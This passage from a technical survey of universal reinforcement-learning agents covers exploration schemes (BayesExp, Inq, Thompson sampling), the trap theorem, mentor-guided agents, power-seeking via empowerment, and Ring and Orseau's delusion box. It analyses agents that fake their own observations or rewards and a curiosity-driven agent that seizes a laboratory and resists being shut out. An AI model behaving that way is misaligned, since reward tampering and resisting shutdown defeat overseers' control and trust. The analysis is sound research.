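This sketch assumes that the agent carries out its plans and that their length doesn't grow. Orseau proved strong optimality for the 2011 agent only for a class of horizon functions, and some restriction is necessary because either assumption can fail. Suppose an agent always looks ten steps ahead and weights all ten equally. If an experiment is worth the same at any of these steps, the agent can plan it for the tenth step, postpone it by one step each time, and never carry it out. If the horizon grows without limit, so does the number of possible outcomes, and a plan can have a high expected surprise even though one unsurprising outcome is almost certain.

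For stochastic environments, Orseau and colleagues proved that the KL agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. The formula for expected information gain shows how this is possible. For any policy $\pi$, the expected gain is a sum over all candidate environments, and one of its terms belongs to the true environment $\mu$. No term is negative, so

$$w(\mu\mid h)\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu^{\pi}\,\|\,\xi^{\pi})\;\le\; V^{*}_{\mathrm{IG}}(h).$$

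Here $\mu^\pi$ and $\xi^\pi$ are the true and predicted probabilities of what happens if the agent follows $\pi$ up to its horizon, and $V^{*}_{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the expected information gain of the best available plan. If the prior has finite entropy, the total gain is limited, so $V^{*}_{\mathrm{IG}}$ tends to zero as the agent keeps choosing the most informative plan. Since the weight of the true environment does not tend to zero, the divergence between $\mu^\pi$ and $\xi^\pi$ must do so for every policy $\pi$, including those the agent never follows.

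For example, suppose the most informative plan is expected to yield 0.001 bits of information and the true environment has a weight of 0.5. The agent's prediction for any plan then diverges from the truth by at most 0.002 bits, so its probability for any event is off by less than 0.03. As with asymptotic optimality, the guarantee covers only what can happen from the agent's current position, so the agent doesn't necessarily learn what would have happened if it had acted differently earlier.

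A knowledge seeker gives up nothing it values by exploring this much, since an action whose result it can already predict is worth 0 bits. It still has to choose between experiments, but learning never conflicts with its goal. Orseau told Muehlhauser that this unifies epistemic rationality (forming accurate beliefs) with instrumental rationality (achieving one's goals).

In the example with Up and Down, the KL agent chooses Down at every step until Down yields a reward, because each try has some chance of revealing $s$ and Up reveals nothing. If $s=100$, it discovers this at step 100, long after the reward seeker has stopped trying Down. If Down never yields a reward, the KL agent chooses it forever and earns nothing, while the reward seeker earns 1/2 at every step except the two when it tried Down.

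## Information gain as the exploration phase of a reward-seeking agent

An agent designed to earn reward should explore more than the reward seeker, which can stop too early, but less than the KL agent, which never stops. It should explore enough to find out what every course of action would lead to, and explore less as less remains to be learned.

The simplest idea is to let the agent seek information until some step $t$ and seek reward from then on. Leike rejects this plan because the right time to switch depends on the true environment, which the agent doesn't know.

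### BayesExp

An agent called BayesExp switches back and forth instead, and uses its own expected information gain to decide when to explore. Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, presented this combination, and Leike later revised the algorithm. The designer chooses a sequence of thresholds $\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2,\ldots$ that falls towards zero. At step $t$ the agent proceeds as follows:

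1. It works out its horizon $H$, the number of steps that cover all but a fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of the remaining discount weight.
2. It finds the plan with the highest expected information gain over the next $H$ steps.
3. If that gain exceeds $\varepsilon_t$, it follows the plan for all $H$ steps. Otherwise it takes one action of the reward-maximising Bayesian agent.

Each burst lasts a full horizon because a valuable reward may lie at the end of a path that long.

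Exploration takes up a shrinking share of the agent's time because a prior with finite entropy limits the total information it can expect to gain. In the example with Up and Down, the prior's entropy is 2 bits. Suppose the threshold is $\varepsilon_t=t^{-1/3}$ and the discount factor is 0.9. At step 1,000,000 the threshold is 0.01 and the horizon is 44 steps. Every burst up to then had an expected gain of more than 0.01 bits, so the agent expects fewer than 200 bursts, which take up less than 1 per cent of its first million steps. (In the true environment $\mu$ the expected number can be higher, but by a factor of at most $1/w(\mu)$.)

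When BayesExp is not exploring, no plan offers more than $\varepsilon_t$ bits of information, so its predictions for every plan are nearly correct and the plan that looks best is nearly the best. BayesExp is therefore weakly asymptotically optimal if $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ grows more slowly than $t$, where $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ is the horizon at step $t$. Leike notes that the designer can always find suitable thresholds if the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

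This guarantee says nothing about speed. Suppose Down starts paying at step 100. BayesExp then behaves like this:

| Steps | Highest expected gain at the start (bits) | Threshold at the start | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 0.81 | 1 | Up |
| 2–4 | 1.42 | 0.79 | Down |
| 5–29 | 0.44 | 0.58 | Up |
| 30–40 | 0.323 | 0.322 | Down |
| 41 to about $2\cdot 10^{31}$ | about $4\cdot 10^{-11}$ | 0.29 | Up |

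The failures up to step 40 leave the agent almost certain that Down will never give a reward, so it expects to learn almost nothing from another try. The threshold takes about $2\cdot 10^{31}$ steps to fall below that expected gain. The agent then tries Down, discovers the reward and keeps collecting it, so its average shortfall tends to zero. AIXI would never have found the reward, but no real machine would run long enough to benefit from the difference.

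Leike thinks concrete convergence rates are likely impossible for a class as large as all computable environments. Under their own assumptions, however, Lattimore and Hutter bound the number of steps on which an agent that combines the two policies is noticeably worse than optimal. Their bound matches the best worst-case guarantee any algorithm can give, and the agent does better in easier environments.

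BayesExp isn't strongly optimal, because each burst gives up almost all the reward the agent could have earned within its horizon. If Down never gives reward, the burst at step 30 lowers the agent's value from 0.5 to 0.16. Later bursts are rarer but longer, and they lower the value even more. The bursts never stop, so the agent's value keeps falling below the optimal value.

### Inq

Cohen and colleagues avoid these recurring losses by making exploration a matter of chance at every step. Their agent is called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. It chooses each action as follows:

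1. It works out the reward-maximising action under its current beliefs.
2. For every length $m=1,2,3,\ldots$ it finds the $m$-step plan with the highest expected information gain. Such a plan is called an expedition, and it includes a response to each percept the agent might receive on the way.
3. It also considers expeditions that would already be under way. For each $m$, these are the best $m$-step plans from one step ago, two steps ago, and so on up to $m-1$ steps ago.
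4. It takes the action prescribed by the $m$-step expedition that began $k$ steps ago with probability
$$\rho(m,k)=\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\,V_{\mathrm{IG}}(m,k)\right\}$$
where $V_{\mathrm{IG}}(m,k)$ is the gain the agent expected from that expedition when it began, and $\eta$ is a positive constant.
5. With the remaining probability, it takes the reward-maximising action.

The first term in the minimum keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. There are $m$ possible starting times for an expedition of length $m$, so together these expeditions get a probability of at most $1/(m(m+1))$. These upper bounds sum to exactly 1 over all lengths.

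The second term makes the agent more likely to explore when it has more to learn. In the two-lever example, if the prior on the environment where lever R gives reward is 1/1024, the first pull of R has an expected information gain of about 0.011 bits. With $\eta=1$, the one-step expedition alone makes Inq pull R with probability 0.011 at each step, so Inq tries it within about 90 steps on average.

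Inq never commits to a whole expedition. To complete one of length $m$, it has to choose that expedition at each of the $m$ steps, unless another choice happens to prescribe the same action. A three-step expedition has a probability of at most 1/36 per step, so the chance of choosing it three times in a row is at most 1 in 46,656. Cohen and colleagues concede that this may seem inefficient, but the value of an agent that committed to long expeditions would drop sharply again and again, as BayesExp's does. The algorithm includes its third step because an agent that did not keep track of its earlier expeditions might have no chance of finishing them.

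### Why Inq's value converges

Cohen and colleagues' proof that Inq is strongly optimal with a bounded horizon has four steps.

**Each expedition becomes improbable.** Let $\rho_m(t)$ be the probability with which Inq starts its best $m$-step expedition at step $t$. It completes the expedition with probability at least $\rho_m(t)^m$, and the expected gain from doing so is at least $\rho_m(t)/\eta$. The expedition therefore contributes at least $\rho_m(t)^{m+1}/\eta$ bits to what the agent expects to learn. The expected gains from successive blocks of $m$ steps add up to at most the entropy of the prior, and there are $m$ ways to divide time into such blocks. This gives

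$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\rho_m(t)^{m+1}\right]\le\frac{m\,\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\mu)}$$

where the factor $1/w(\mu)$ converts the agent's own expectation into the expectation in the true environment. Infinitely many non-negative terms can have a finite sum only if they tend to zero, so $\rho_m(t)$ tends to zero with probability 1. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) uses the same argument for an agent that explores by letting a human mentor control an episode. There the sum of the squared exploration probabilities has a finite expectation, which corresponds to $m=1$ here.

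**The total probability of exploring tends to zero.** This doesn't follow just from each expedition's probability tending to zero, because there are infinitely many lengths. The cap limits the combined probability of expeditions of 100 steps or more to at most 1 per cent at any time. There are finitely many shorter expeditions, so their combined probability tends to zero. The same argument works for any other percentage.

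For each $m$, $\rho_m(t)$ has a fixed cap of $1/(m^2(m+1))$, so it can tend to zero only if the expected information gain does. As the gain tends to zero, Inq's predictions for all $m$-step plans converge to the truth, for the same reason as the KL agent's.

**The agent's value converges to the optimal value.** If the horizon is bounded, there is a length $m$ such that rewards more than $m$ steps ahead hardly matter, however old the agent is. The agent eventually predicts the results of all $m$-step plans almost correctly, so the plan it considers best is almost as good as the true best. The chance that it explores during those $m$ steps also tends to zero, so it almost always carries out that plan.

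Inq is incomputable when it considers all computable environments, and Cohen and colleagues note that no computable policy can be strongly optimal in that class. Inq is computable when it considers only a finite list of environments.

### When the horizon keeps growing

Geometric discounting has a bounded horizon but not a finite one. It gives some weight to every future reward, but the length of future that matters doesn't grow as the agent ages. The proof needs this bound because it shows only that predictions become accurate over each fixed length of future. If the relevant length grows with the agent's age, it may grow faster than the agent learns.

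With the discount weights $\gamma_t=e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, for example, the agent needs about 940 steps to cover 99 per cent of the remaining weight at step 10,000, and about 9,200 at step 1,000,000. This horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age, so BayesExp can still be weakly optimal, but nobody has shown whether Inq is strongly optimal for these weights. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, but they leave the question open.

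### Random exploration at a falling rate

Inq is much more complicated than the strategy that was strongly optimal for two slot machines, which played the apparently worse machine with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* explains that such a strategy can fail in general environments because some facts may be visible only at rare moments.

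Suppose Up gives a reward of 1/2 and Down gives 0, but from some step on, choosing Down at a step that is a power of two also gives a reward of 1 at every later step. An agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ tries Down at step 1,024 with probability 1/1,024, at step 2,048 with probability 1/2,048, and so on. The chance that it ever tries Down at one of these steps is less than 0.2 per cent. If it never does and the discount factor is 0.9, its value at each of these steps is 0.5, while choosing Down would give 0.9. The agent therefore falls short by 0.4 at every power of two, but its average shortfall tends to zero because these steps are so rare.

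An exploration rate that falls more slowly than $1/t$ would help in this environment, but it would fail if the opportunity were rarer still. Inq's exploration doesn't follow a fixed schedule. If the agent gives some weight to environments in which powers of two are special, the expected information gain from Down rises at those steps, and the probability that Inq tries Down may rise too.

### Thompson sampling

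Another way to explore is to act on a random guess about the environment. Thompson proposed this in 1933 for choosing between options like slot machines, and *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) adapted it to universal agents. The agent draws one environment at random according to its posterior weights, follows the best policy for that environment for one horizon, and then draws again.

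If the agent draws an environment that predicts more reward than the true one can provide, acting on it yields less reward than predicted, which is evidence against that environment. An environment that predicts too little reward is harder to rule out, because following its best policy may produce exactly what it predicts. But the true environment's weight never tends to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it or one with an equally good policy, and then gets more reward than the low prediction. This reasoning is fairly easy to turn into a proof for a deterministic class, but in stochastic environments a low reward may just be bad luck, so the published proof uses a different argument.

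Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning its expected shortfall tends to zero. Unlike the result for BayesExp, this holds for every discount function. Cohen and colleagues call Thompson sampling weakly optimal, as do Aslanides and colleagues, but Leike and colleagues left open whether it is. In general, neither optimality in mean nor weak optimality implies the other. The first requires large mistakes to become improbable at any given late step, while the second requires that, with probability 1, the share of time they take up tends to zero.

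Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. In the counterexample, staying put pays 1/2 per step, and a path that starts two moves away may open at some unknown step and lead to a better reward. In the true environment it never opens. However often the agent has checked, its history is still consistent with some environments in which the path opens later, so it keeps drawing one of them and setting out. After the first move, turning back would be best, but the agent is committed to the policy of the environment it drew and makes the second move as well. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value is then at least 0.045 below the best attainable. This happens infinitely often, so the shortfall doesn't converge to zero. Leike and colleagues expect that drawing a new environment at every step could fix this under strong assumptions about discounting, though Leike calls that very inefficient in practice.

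An agent that uses Thompson sampling tests only policies that would be best in some environment it considers possible. Suppose a third lever never pays but prints a message that the agent can't yet predict. BayesExp and Inq may pull the lever to read the message, while a Thompson sampling agent has no reason to. The Thompson sampling agent therefore wastes less time on irrelevant facts, but it doesn't necessarily learn to predict the results of actions it doesn't take.

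Thompson sampling can still explore far more than is worthwhile. Leike and colleagues describe a problem with one safe option and $n$ others, of which one gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. If there are 100 others and the safe option gives 0.99, an agent that always takes the safe option gets 1 unit less reward over 100 steps than an agent that knows the best option. Thompson sampling tries about 50 options before it finds the best one and loses about 50 units. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Bayesian agent stays with the safe option forever. It is not asymptotically optimal, because it loses 0.01 per step, but few designers would prefer an agent that does this much exploring to gain that 0.01.

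Leike and colleagues also measure regret, the expected total reward that an agent loses by not following the best policy from the first step. If the agent can always recover from its mistakes and its discount function satisfies certain conditions, Thompson sampling's average regret per step tends to zero. Recovery is a strong requirement under geometric discounting because the horizon never grows, so the environment must let the agent recover faster as time passes.

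### Inq in two mazes

Cohen and colleagues compared Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling in Aslanides's program AIXIjs. They used grids of 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 tiles and otherwise kept Aslanides's settings (one dispenser that gives reward with probability 0.75, 50 simulations, 600 samples and a planning horizon of six steps). They set $\eta$ to 1 after finding that values up to 1 worked well.

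The short planning horizon also limits Inq's expeditions to six steps. That still leaves 21 combinations of length and starting time, and the algorithm calls the planner for each of them as well as for the reward-maximising action.

| | 10 × 10 grid | 20 × 20 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Inq compared with BayesExp | about equal | about equal |
| Inq compared with Thompson sampling | about equal | Inq better |

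Cohen and colleagues suggest that Thompson sampling fell behind on the large grid because its planner looks only six steps ahead. If the agent draws an environment whose dispenser is farther away than that, the planner finds no reward and the agent moves at random. From a corner of an open grid, an agent can reach 28 tiles in six moves, which is 28 per cent of the small grid but only 7 per cent of the large one. Inq and BayesExp don't have this problem, because a nearby tile they haven't visited always offers some information.

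The result therefore favours information gain when an agent can't plan far ahead, but it doesn't show that Thompson sampling would still perform worse with a better planner. The mazes also don't test what distinguishes Inq in theory. Exploring them well mostly means visiting new tiles, which BayesExp also does, and they contain none of the rare opportunities that make general environments hard to learn.

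## Traps, destruction and the cost of exploring everything

An agent exploring a maze loses little more than time, but in an environment with traps, an agent that tests every option will eventually test the traps too. Leike and colleagues remarked that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap because it "might contain hidden treasure". Cohen, Catt and Hutter, who designed Inq, formalized this remark as a theorem in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

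### The theorem

Suppose an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, and no course of action in its true environment has a value approaching the maximum of 1. Then, with probability 1, every event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent.

The condition on the true environment is called the No Heaven assumption. It rules out receiving near-maximal reward forever, but allows frequent maximal rewards. If the best available rewards alternate between 1 and 0 and the discount factor is 0.9, the value never rises above 0.53, so the assumption holds.

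An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps encountering a kind of situation where a fixed, computable plan of $k$ steps would bring the event about with at least a fixed probability $\varepsilon$. A program must also be able to tell from the history when that situation occurs. If no such opportunity exists, the event has become inaccessible.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter leave "destruction" undefined because the theorem holds for any set of histories. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that percepts no longer depend on the agent's actions. They call the agent incapacitated if destruction becomes inaccessible, reasoning that a person or an autopilot unable to destroy itself must have lost a great deal of ability.

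### Why the agent has to try everything

Suppose the action Up gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. Pressing a red button gives no reward and has a 1% chance of killing the agent, after which all rewards are 0. If an agent presses the button 12 times, survives and never presses it again, it earns 1/2 per step from then on, which is the most it can get.

This agent can miss a reward in the same way as AIXI did when it stopped trying Down. Another environment could be identical up to the 13th press, but give a reward of 1 at that press and at every step afterwards. The agent never finds out, so its value stays at 1/2 when it could be 1. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in both environments must therefore press a 13th time. The same argument applies to the 14th press and every later one, so such an agent keeps pressing until it dies. It has about a 5 per cent chance of surviving 300 presses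 and no chance of surviving infinitely many.

The general proof replaces the button with any computable plan of any fixed length. It relies on the No Heaven assumption because an agent that already received a reward of nearly 1 per step would lose almost nothing by ignoring the button. But according to Cohen, Catt and Hutter, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even if the assumption is false.

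For weakly optimal agents, the theorem covers only opportunities that occur at a positive fraction of time steps in the long run. Such an agent must press the button infinitely often if it works at one step in every hundred, but can ignore it if it works only at steps that are powers of two, because losses at such rare steps don't affect the long-run average.

"Incapacitated" is too strong a word for some of the cases the theorem covers. Suppose the $n$th press of a button kills the agent with probability $1/(n+1)^2$. An agent that presses forever survives with probability 1/2. Its destruction has become inaccessible in the technical sense, because the button gets safer and no fixed $\varepsilon$ works for every later opportunity, but the agent has lost no abilities. The theorem guarantees destruction only if the danger stays above some fixed level and the agent keeps having access to it.

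### How much the result matters

Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret fall into traps. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker standard, because it ignores losses from past mistakes. The new result is that even this standard leads to destruction or incapacitation. Much reinforcement learning research avoids the issue by assuming that the agent can get from every state to every other, so that no mistake is permanent.

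The argument relies on environments that few people would take seriously, such as one where the 13th press of a deadly button leads to endless reward. A commenter on Cohen's forum post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* objected that the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so a real agent doesn't need to explore so exhaustively. Cohen replied that we are only "pretty sure" of this, and that an agent facing more realistic kinds of uncertainty must still choose between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. But a designer doesn't have to demand success in every computable environment, and the proof doesn't apply without that demand.

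Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider it reasonable that AIXI may stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worthwhile, although this prevents it from being asymptotically optimal. They give the example of one of them wondering as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would make it possible to fly. Never testing this was the right decision, even though it might have meant missing something wonderful.

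### Why a knowledge seeker avoids traps

Although the KL agent explores for its own sake, Orseau and colleagues showed that it avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. It does so because, once trapped, it could no longer learn anything outside the trap.

Suppose the agent can do ten experiments, one per step, each worth 1 bit. It can also open a door that it is 90 per cent sure leads to a sealed room, where every percept is the same forever. Otherwise the door is harmless and the agent can carry on. Opening the door shows the agent which is true, and that information is worth 0.469 bits.

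| Plan | Steps needed | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door, then do the experiments if still free | 11 | 1.469 bits |
| Do nine experiments, then open the door | 10 | 9.469 bits |
| Do all ten experiments | 10 | 10 bits |
| Do all ten experiments, then open the door | 11 | 10.469 bits |

An agent with ten steps to live never opens the door, but one with eleven opens it at the last step, when it has no later experiments to lose by being trapped. So an agent that avoids a suspected trap may only be postponing it. If the agent lives forever and its prior has finite entropy, the information available elsewhere eventually runs low. With a discount factor of 0.99, opening the door becomes worthwhile when other experiments yield less than about 0.005 bits per step, unless the agent has already found a safer way to learn what is behind the door.

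If the agent is certain that the door leads to a trap, opening it offers no information, so the agent stays out as long as it has anything else to learn. An agent with a guarantee of optimal reward can't rely on such evidence, because there is always some computable environment in which the next attempt brings a reward. The KL agent can still walk into a trap that its beliefs give it no reason to expect. Ring and Orseau also found that the threat of death makes their knowledge seeker somewhat more timid.

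### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen's advice in the forum post is blunt: "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." A person or another trusted agent should do it instead. The agent Mentee follows this advice. At each step it either takes the action that maximises expected reward under its current beliefs or lets a mentor choose. It starts with a finite-entropy prior over environments and another over policies the mentor might be following, and it updates the second only when the mentor acts. The probability that it defers to the mentor is

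$$\beta=\sum_{m\ge 1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\sum_{0\le k<m}\min\big(\eta\,V_{\mathrm{IG}}(m,k)/m,\;1\big)$$

where $V_{\mathrm{IG}}(m,k)$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps under the mentor's control. The constant $\eta$ sets how readily it asks for help. The formula closely resembles Inq's, but the expected gain comes from watching the mentor instead of from the most informative plan, and it includes information about the mentor's policy.

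Dividing $V_{\mathrm{IG}}$ by $m$ turns the total gain into a gain per step. If the mentor's actions have steadily offered 1 bit per step and $\eta=0.1$, the sum is 0.1, so Mentee defers one time in ten. When the gain falls to 0.01 bits per step, it defers one time in a thousand.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove two things, assuming a bounded horizon and a prior that includes the mentor's true policy. With probability 1, the chance of deferring tends to zero, and Mentee's value is eventually at least as high as the mentor's, up to an error that vanishes:

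$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\big[V^{\text{Mentee}}_\mu(h_t)-V^{\text{mentor}}_\mu(h_t)\big]\ge 0$$

As with Inq, there is only a finite amount to learn, so Mentee comes to predict accurately what would happen under the mentor's control. If the mentor's policy were clearly better than its own, Mentee would detect this and change its behaviour. The mentor needn't be an expert, and Mentee may surpass it. But Mentee can miss a reward that the mentor never looks for, so it isn't asymptotically optimal and the destruction theorem doesn't apply to it.

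The guarantee doesn't make Mentee safe, because Mentee can still make a fatal mistake when it acts on its own beliefs, as its designers acknowledge. Like asymptotic optimality, the guarantee also has the weakness that it still holds if Mentee has fallen into an inescapable trap, since the mentor could do no better from there.

Alternatively, a human can block dangerous actions as they come up. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prefer this when the human can recognise every danger, because it interferes less. But a mentor may avoid a complex and dangerous sequence of actions merely because it is unfamiliar, without being able to recognise the danger, and this also makes Mentee's exploration safer.

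### Mentee among traps

Cohen, Catt and Hutter ran their experiment on the kind of 10 by 10 grid they had used to test Inq, but added traps. Each tile was a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every later step. Dispensers gave rewards of 1 and were at least five moves from the start. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. The agents planned as they had in the Inq test, but with 1,200 samples per decision instead of 600.

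Mentee earned more reward on average over 20 runs than BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and its own mentor. The other three learning agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on 6.7 per cent of steps, with a reported spread of 2.5 percentage points. Its chance of deferring fell slowly, and when the mentor led it away from a dispenser, the way its planner samples possible futures delayed its return.

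The result shows that a little help from a weak mentor can be enough, but the comparison favours Mentee because its mentor knew what mattered most. The experiment also leaves out a plain Bayesian reward maximiser. Every agent initially considered each tile equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. With such a high chance of losing 30 per step forever, a Bayesian agent that planned well would probably avoid unknown tiles. It would earn nothing, but still do better than the agents that fell into traps.

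### Is a weaker guarantee useful?

One could give up asymptotic optimality and simply maximise expected reward. When a reader of the forum post suggested this, Cohen agreed that a Bayesian agent handles the trade-off between learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one. But how much a Bayesian agent explores depends on its prior, and almost any policy is optimal under some universal prior. Cohen would give the Bayesian agent a mentor. Parents protect children in a similar way, by keeping them where mistakes are survivable until they know enough to judge the remaining dangers.

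Another reader asked whether any guarantee weaker than weak optimality could be useful without reducing to expected utility maximisation. Cohen had no good answer beyond Mentee's theorem. The reader then suggested comparing an agent with the best member of a limited class of algorithms, but saw a problem with the obvious classes. The class of fast algorithms, for example, includes one that picks the best action at every step by luck, so matching the best member would again require trying everything. Mentee's guarantee avoids this problem because it is relative only to the mentor, whose policy the agent can observe. The guarantee is therefore achievable, but its value is limited by how good the mentor is.

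### Does curiosity lead to a desire for control?

An agent that avoids traps keeps its options open, which looks a little like seeking power. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues that the connection is direct. Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's next actions and what happens afterwards. An agent that can press one of eight buttons has 3 bits of empowerment if each button turns on a different light, and none if all the buttons are broken.

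Their argument concerns Self-AIXI, a 2023 variant of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of planning through every possible future. Let $\pi^*$ be the optimal policy under the agent's beliefs and $\zeta$ the agent's prediction of its own behaviour. They define variational empowerment over the next $k$ steps, in effect, as

$$\mathcal{E}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_i\,\|\,\zeta_i)\right]+\mathcal{I}$$

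where $\mathcal{I}$ is ordinary empowerment. As the agent learns, $\zeta$ approaches $\pi^*$ and the divergence falls to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that learning maximises empowerment, and that an agent may therefore seek power for its own sake and not only to secure reward.

This doesn't follow, because a shrinking divergence brings $\mathcal{E}$ closer to $\mathcal{I}$ but doesn't determine how large $\mathcal{I}$ is. Suppose one room gives a reward of 1 per step and has only broken buttons, while another gives 0.9 and has eight working buttons. The optimal policy is to stay in the first room. An agent that has learned this policy perfectly has zero divergence and zero empowerment.

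Nor does $\mathcal{I}$ appear in the rule by which their agent chooses actions. That rule subtracts $\lambda\ln(\pi^*/\zeta)$ from the value of each action, and the original Self-AIXI is the case $\lambda=0$. If $\lambda$ is positive, as in the main text, the extra term penalises exactly those actions that the optimal policy favours more than the agent does. It therefore pushes the agent away from the optimal policy, not towards it. (An appendix at one point makes $\lambda$ negative, which would reverse the effect.)

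Empowerment, which the paper also treats as a form of curiosity, can be entirely separate from how much an agent has to learn. If an agent already knows what all eight buttons do, it has 3 bits of control but learns nothing by pressing them. An agent watching an unfamiliar film can learn a lot, even though it has no control over the film.

A forum summary, *Universal AI Maximizes Variational Empowerment*, raises a more plausible concern, that an AI devoted purely to science might try to secure more equipment and computing power. Suppose a knowledge seeker has 20 steps left and can learn 0.5 bits per step. If it can spend one step taking control of a laboratory where it would learn 1 bit per step, it expects 19 bits instead of 10. It would take the laboratory and, for the same reason, resist being shut out. But this is the familiar instrumental argument for seeking power, with information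 in place of reward, and it applies only where control helps the agent learn.

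## Agents that can falsify their own observations or rewrite themselves

A knowledge-seeking agent that takes over a laboratory still aims to learn what is true. But an agent with that much control can probably also alter its own sensors, and perhaps the computer that runs it. AIXI's formula can represent changes to the sensors, because a device that alters them is part of the environment, but not changes to the computer, because the formula assumes that the same rule will choose every later action.

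### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau model control over the sensors with a delusion box, a device that sits between the world and the agent. The agent's action then has two parts. One part acts on the world as usual, and the other is a program $d_t$ for the box. If the world produces the observation $o^{e}_t$, the agent receives

$$o_t=d_t(o^{e}_t)$$

At the start, the program passes everything through unchanged. Nothing else in the world can read the program, so the box affects only what the agent sees. The box stands for anything with this effect, such as a way to reprogram the hardware that delivers rewards.

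The agent doesn't know at first that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to assign the box's existence a probability, $P$, as high as they need for their argument. They then consider the four agents described in the first section.

**The reward maximiser** can program the box to show it the maximum reward of 1 at every step, so using the box is worth at least $P$ per step on average. Suppose it would earn $\bar r$ per step without using the box if there is one. If there is no box, it can earn at most 1. Using the box is therefore better when

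$$P> P\,\bar r+(1-P),\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that earns 0.5 per step without the box will start using it by the time $P$ passes 2/3. For an agent that earns 0.9 per step, the threshold is about 0.91. The calculation favours not using the box, since it assumes that in a world without one, an agent gets nothing for trying to use it and full reward for not trying. But it doesn't show that $P$ will ever get that high. AIXI can stop exploring early, and an AIXI agent that already earns 0.9 per step may never test the box.

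**The goal seeker** values its goal half as much for every step it takes to reach it. Suppose faking the right observations with the box takes $k$ steps, actually reaching the goal takes $l$, and the agent assigns probability $P$ to the box working. Using the box is then worth at least $P\cdot 2^{-k}$ and reaching the goal is worth $2^{-l}$, so the agent uses the box when $P>2^{k-l}$. For example, if a robot's goal is to see the view from a summit ten steps away, and it can fake the view in one step, it will use the box even if it assigns only a 1 in 500 probability to the box working.

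**The prediction seeker** eliminates at least half of the remaining weight on candidate environments with each mistake, so it needs about $\log_2(1/w)$ mistakes to learn a fact with prior weight $w$. Suppose the environments with a box have a combined weight of 1/1,000, and the true environment has a weight of $2^{-1000}$. The agent becomes confident that there is a box after about 10 mistakes, but might need 1,000 to learn everything else about its world. It can stop learning after the first 10 and make the box print a fixed sequence, which it then predicts perfectly.

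The reward maximiser has to overwrite only its reward, so it can still observe the world. The other two agents replace their observations and can no longer observe it. Ring and Orseau compare the reward maximiser's behaviour to drug use, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason, and they consider the other two agents more like humans.

### Why the knowledge seeker has no lasting use for the box

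The agent chooses the box's program as part of its action, so an agent that understands the box learns nothing from an observation it has used the program to create. Orseau explained in Muehlhauser's interview that knowledge, unlike reward, can't be faked by manipulating the environment.

Ring and Orseau's argument uses the same weights as the argument about prediction. If the agent always shows itself a fixed sequence, its history remains consistent with every environment that contains a box, so the probability of that history can't fall below 1/1,000. If the agent observes the world instead, it can lower the probability towards $2^{-1000}$. A Shannon agent therefore gets about 10 bits from the fixed sequence and up to 1,000 from the world. The square agent also prefers the world, but by less than 0.001 units of utility.

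The box can't increase the value of a single observation either. Suppose the next observation is one of eight equally likely symbols, which is worth 3 bits to the Shannon agent. A program that merges the symbols into two groups of four leaves 1 bit, one that always prints the same symbol leaves 0, and one that swaps symbols leaves all 3. A fixed function of an observation can't be more surprising on average than the observation itself, or more informative about the environment.

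A knowledge seeker may still try the box. If it gives the box a probability of 1/2, a test that settles the question gives it 1 bit of information. So Ring and Orseau say only that the agent won't use the box consistently. Their argument is about a version that already knows its environment, but they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

This immunity also depends on the box having no noise of its own. If its program could read a random number generator in the circuitry, the square and Shannon agents might watch the numbers forever, as they did with lever L. The KL agent would stop watching once it recognised the numbers as noise.

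Hibbard remarks that Ring and Orseau's arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau call them "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs. Hibbard also points out that the arguments concern agents whose utility functions depend only on observations. A utility function that also depends on actions could give a low value to using the delusion box. Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility from a learned model of the world.

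### Agents whose code can change

In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) let the environment read the agent's code and let the agent rewrite that code. They test their agents with an offer called the Simpleton Gambit. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent is offered more reward than it could get in any other way if it changes itself so that it can only repeat a default action.

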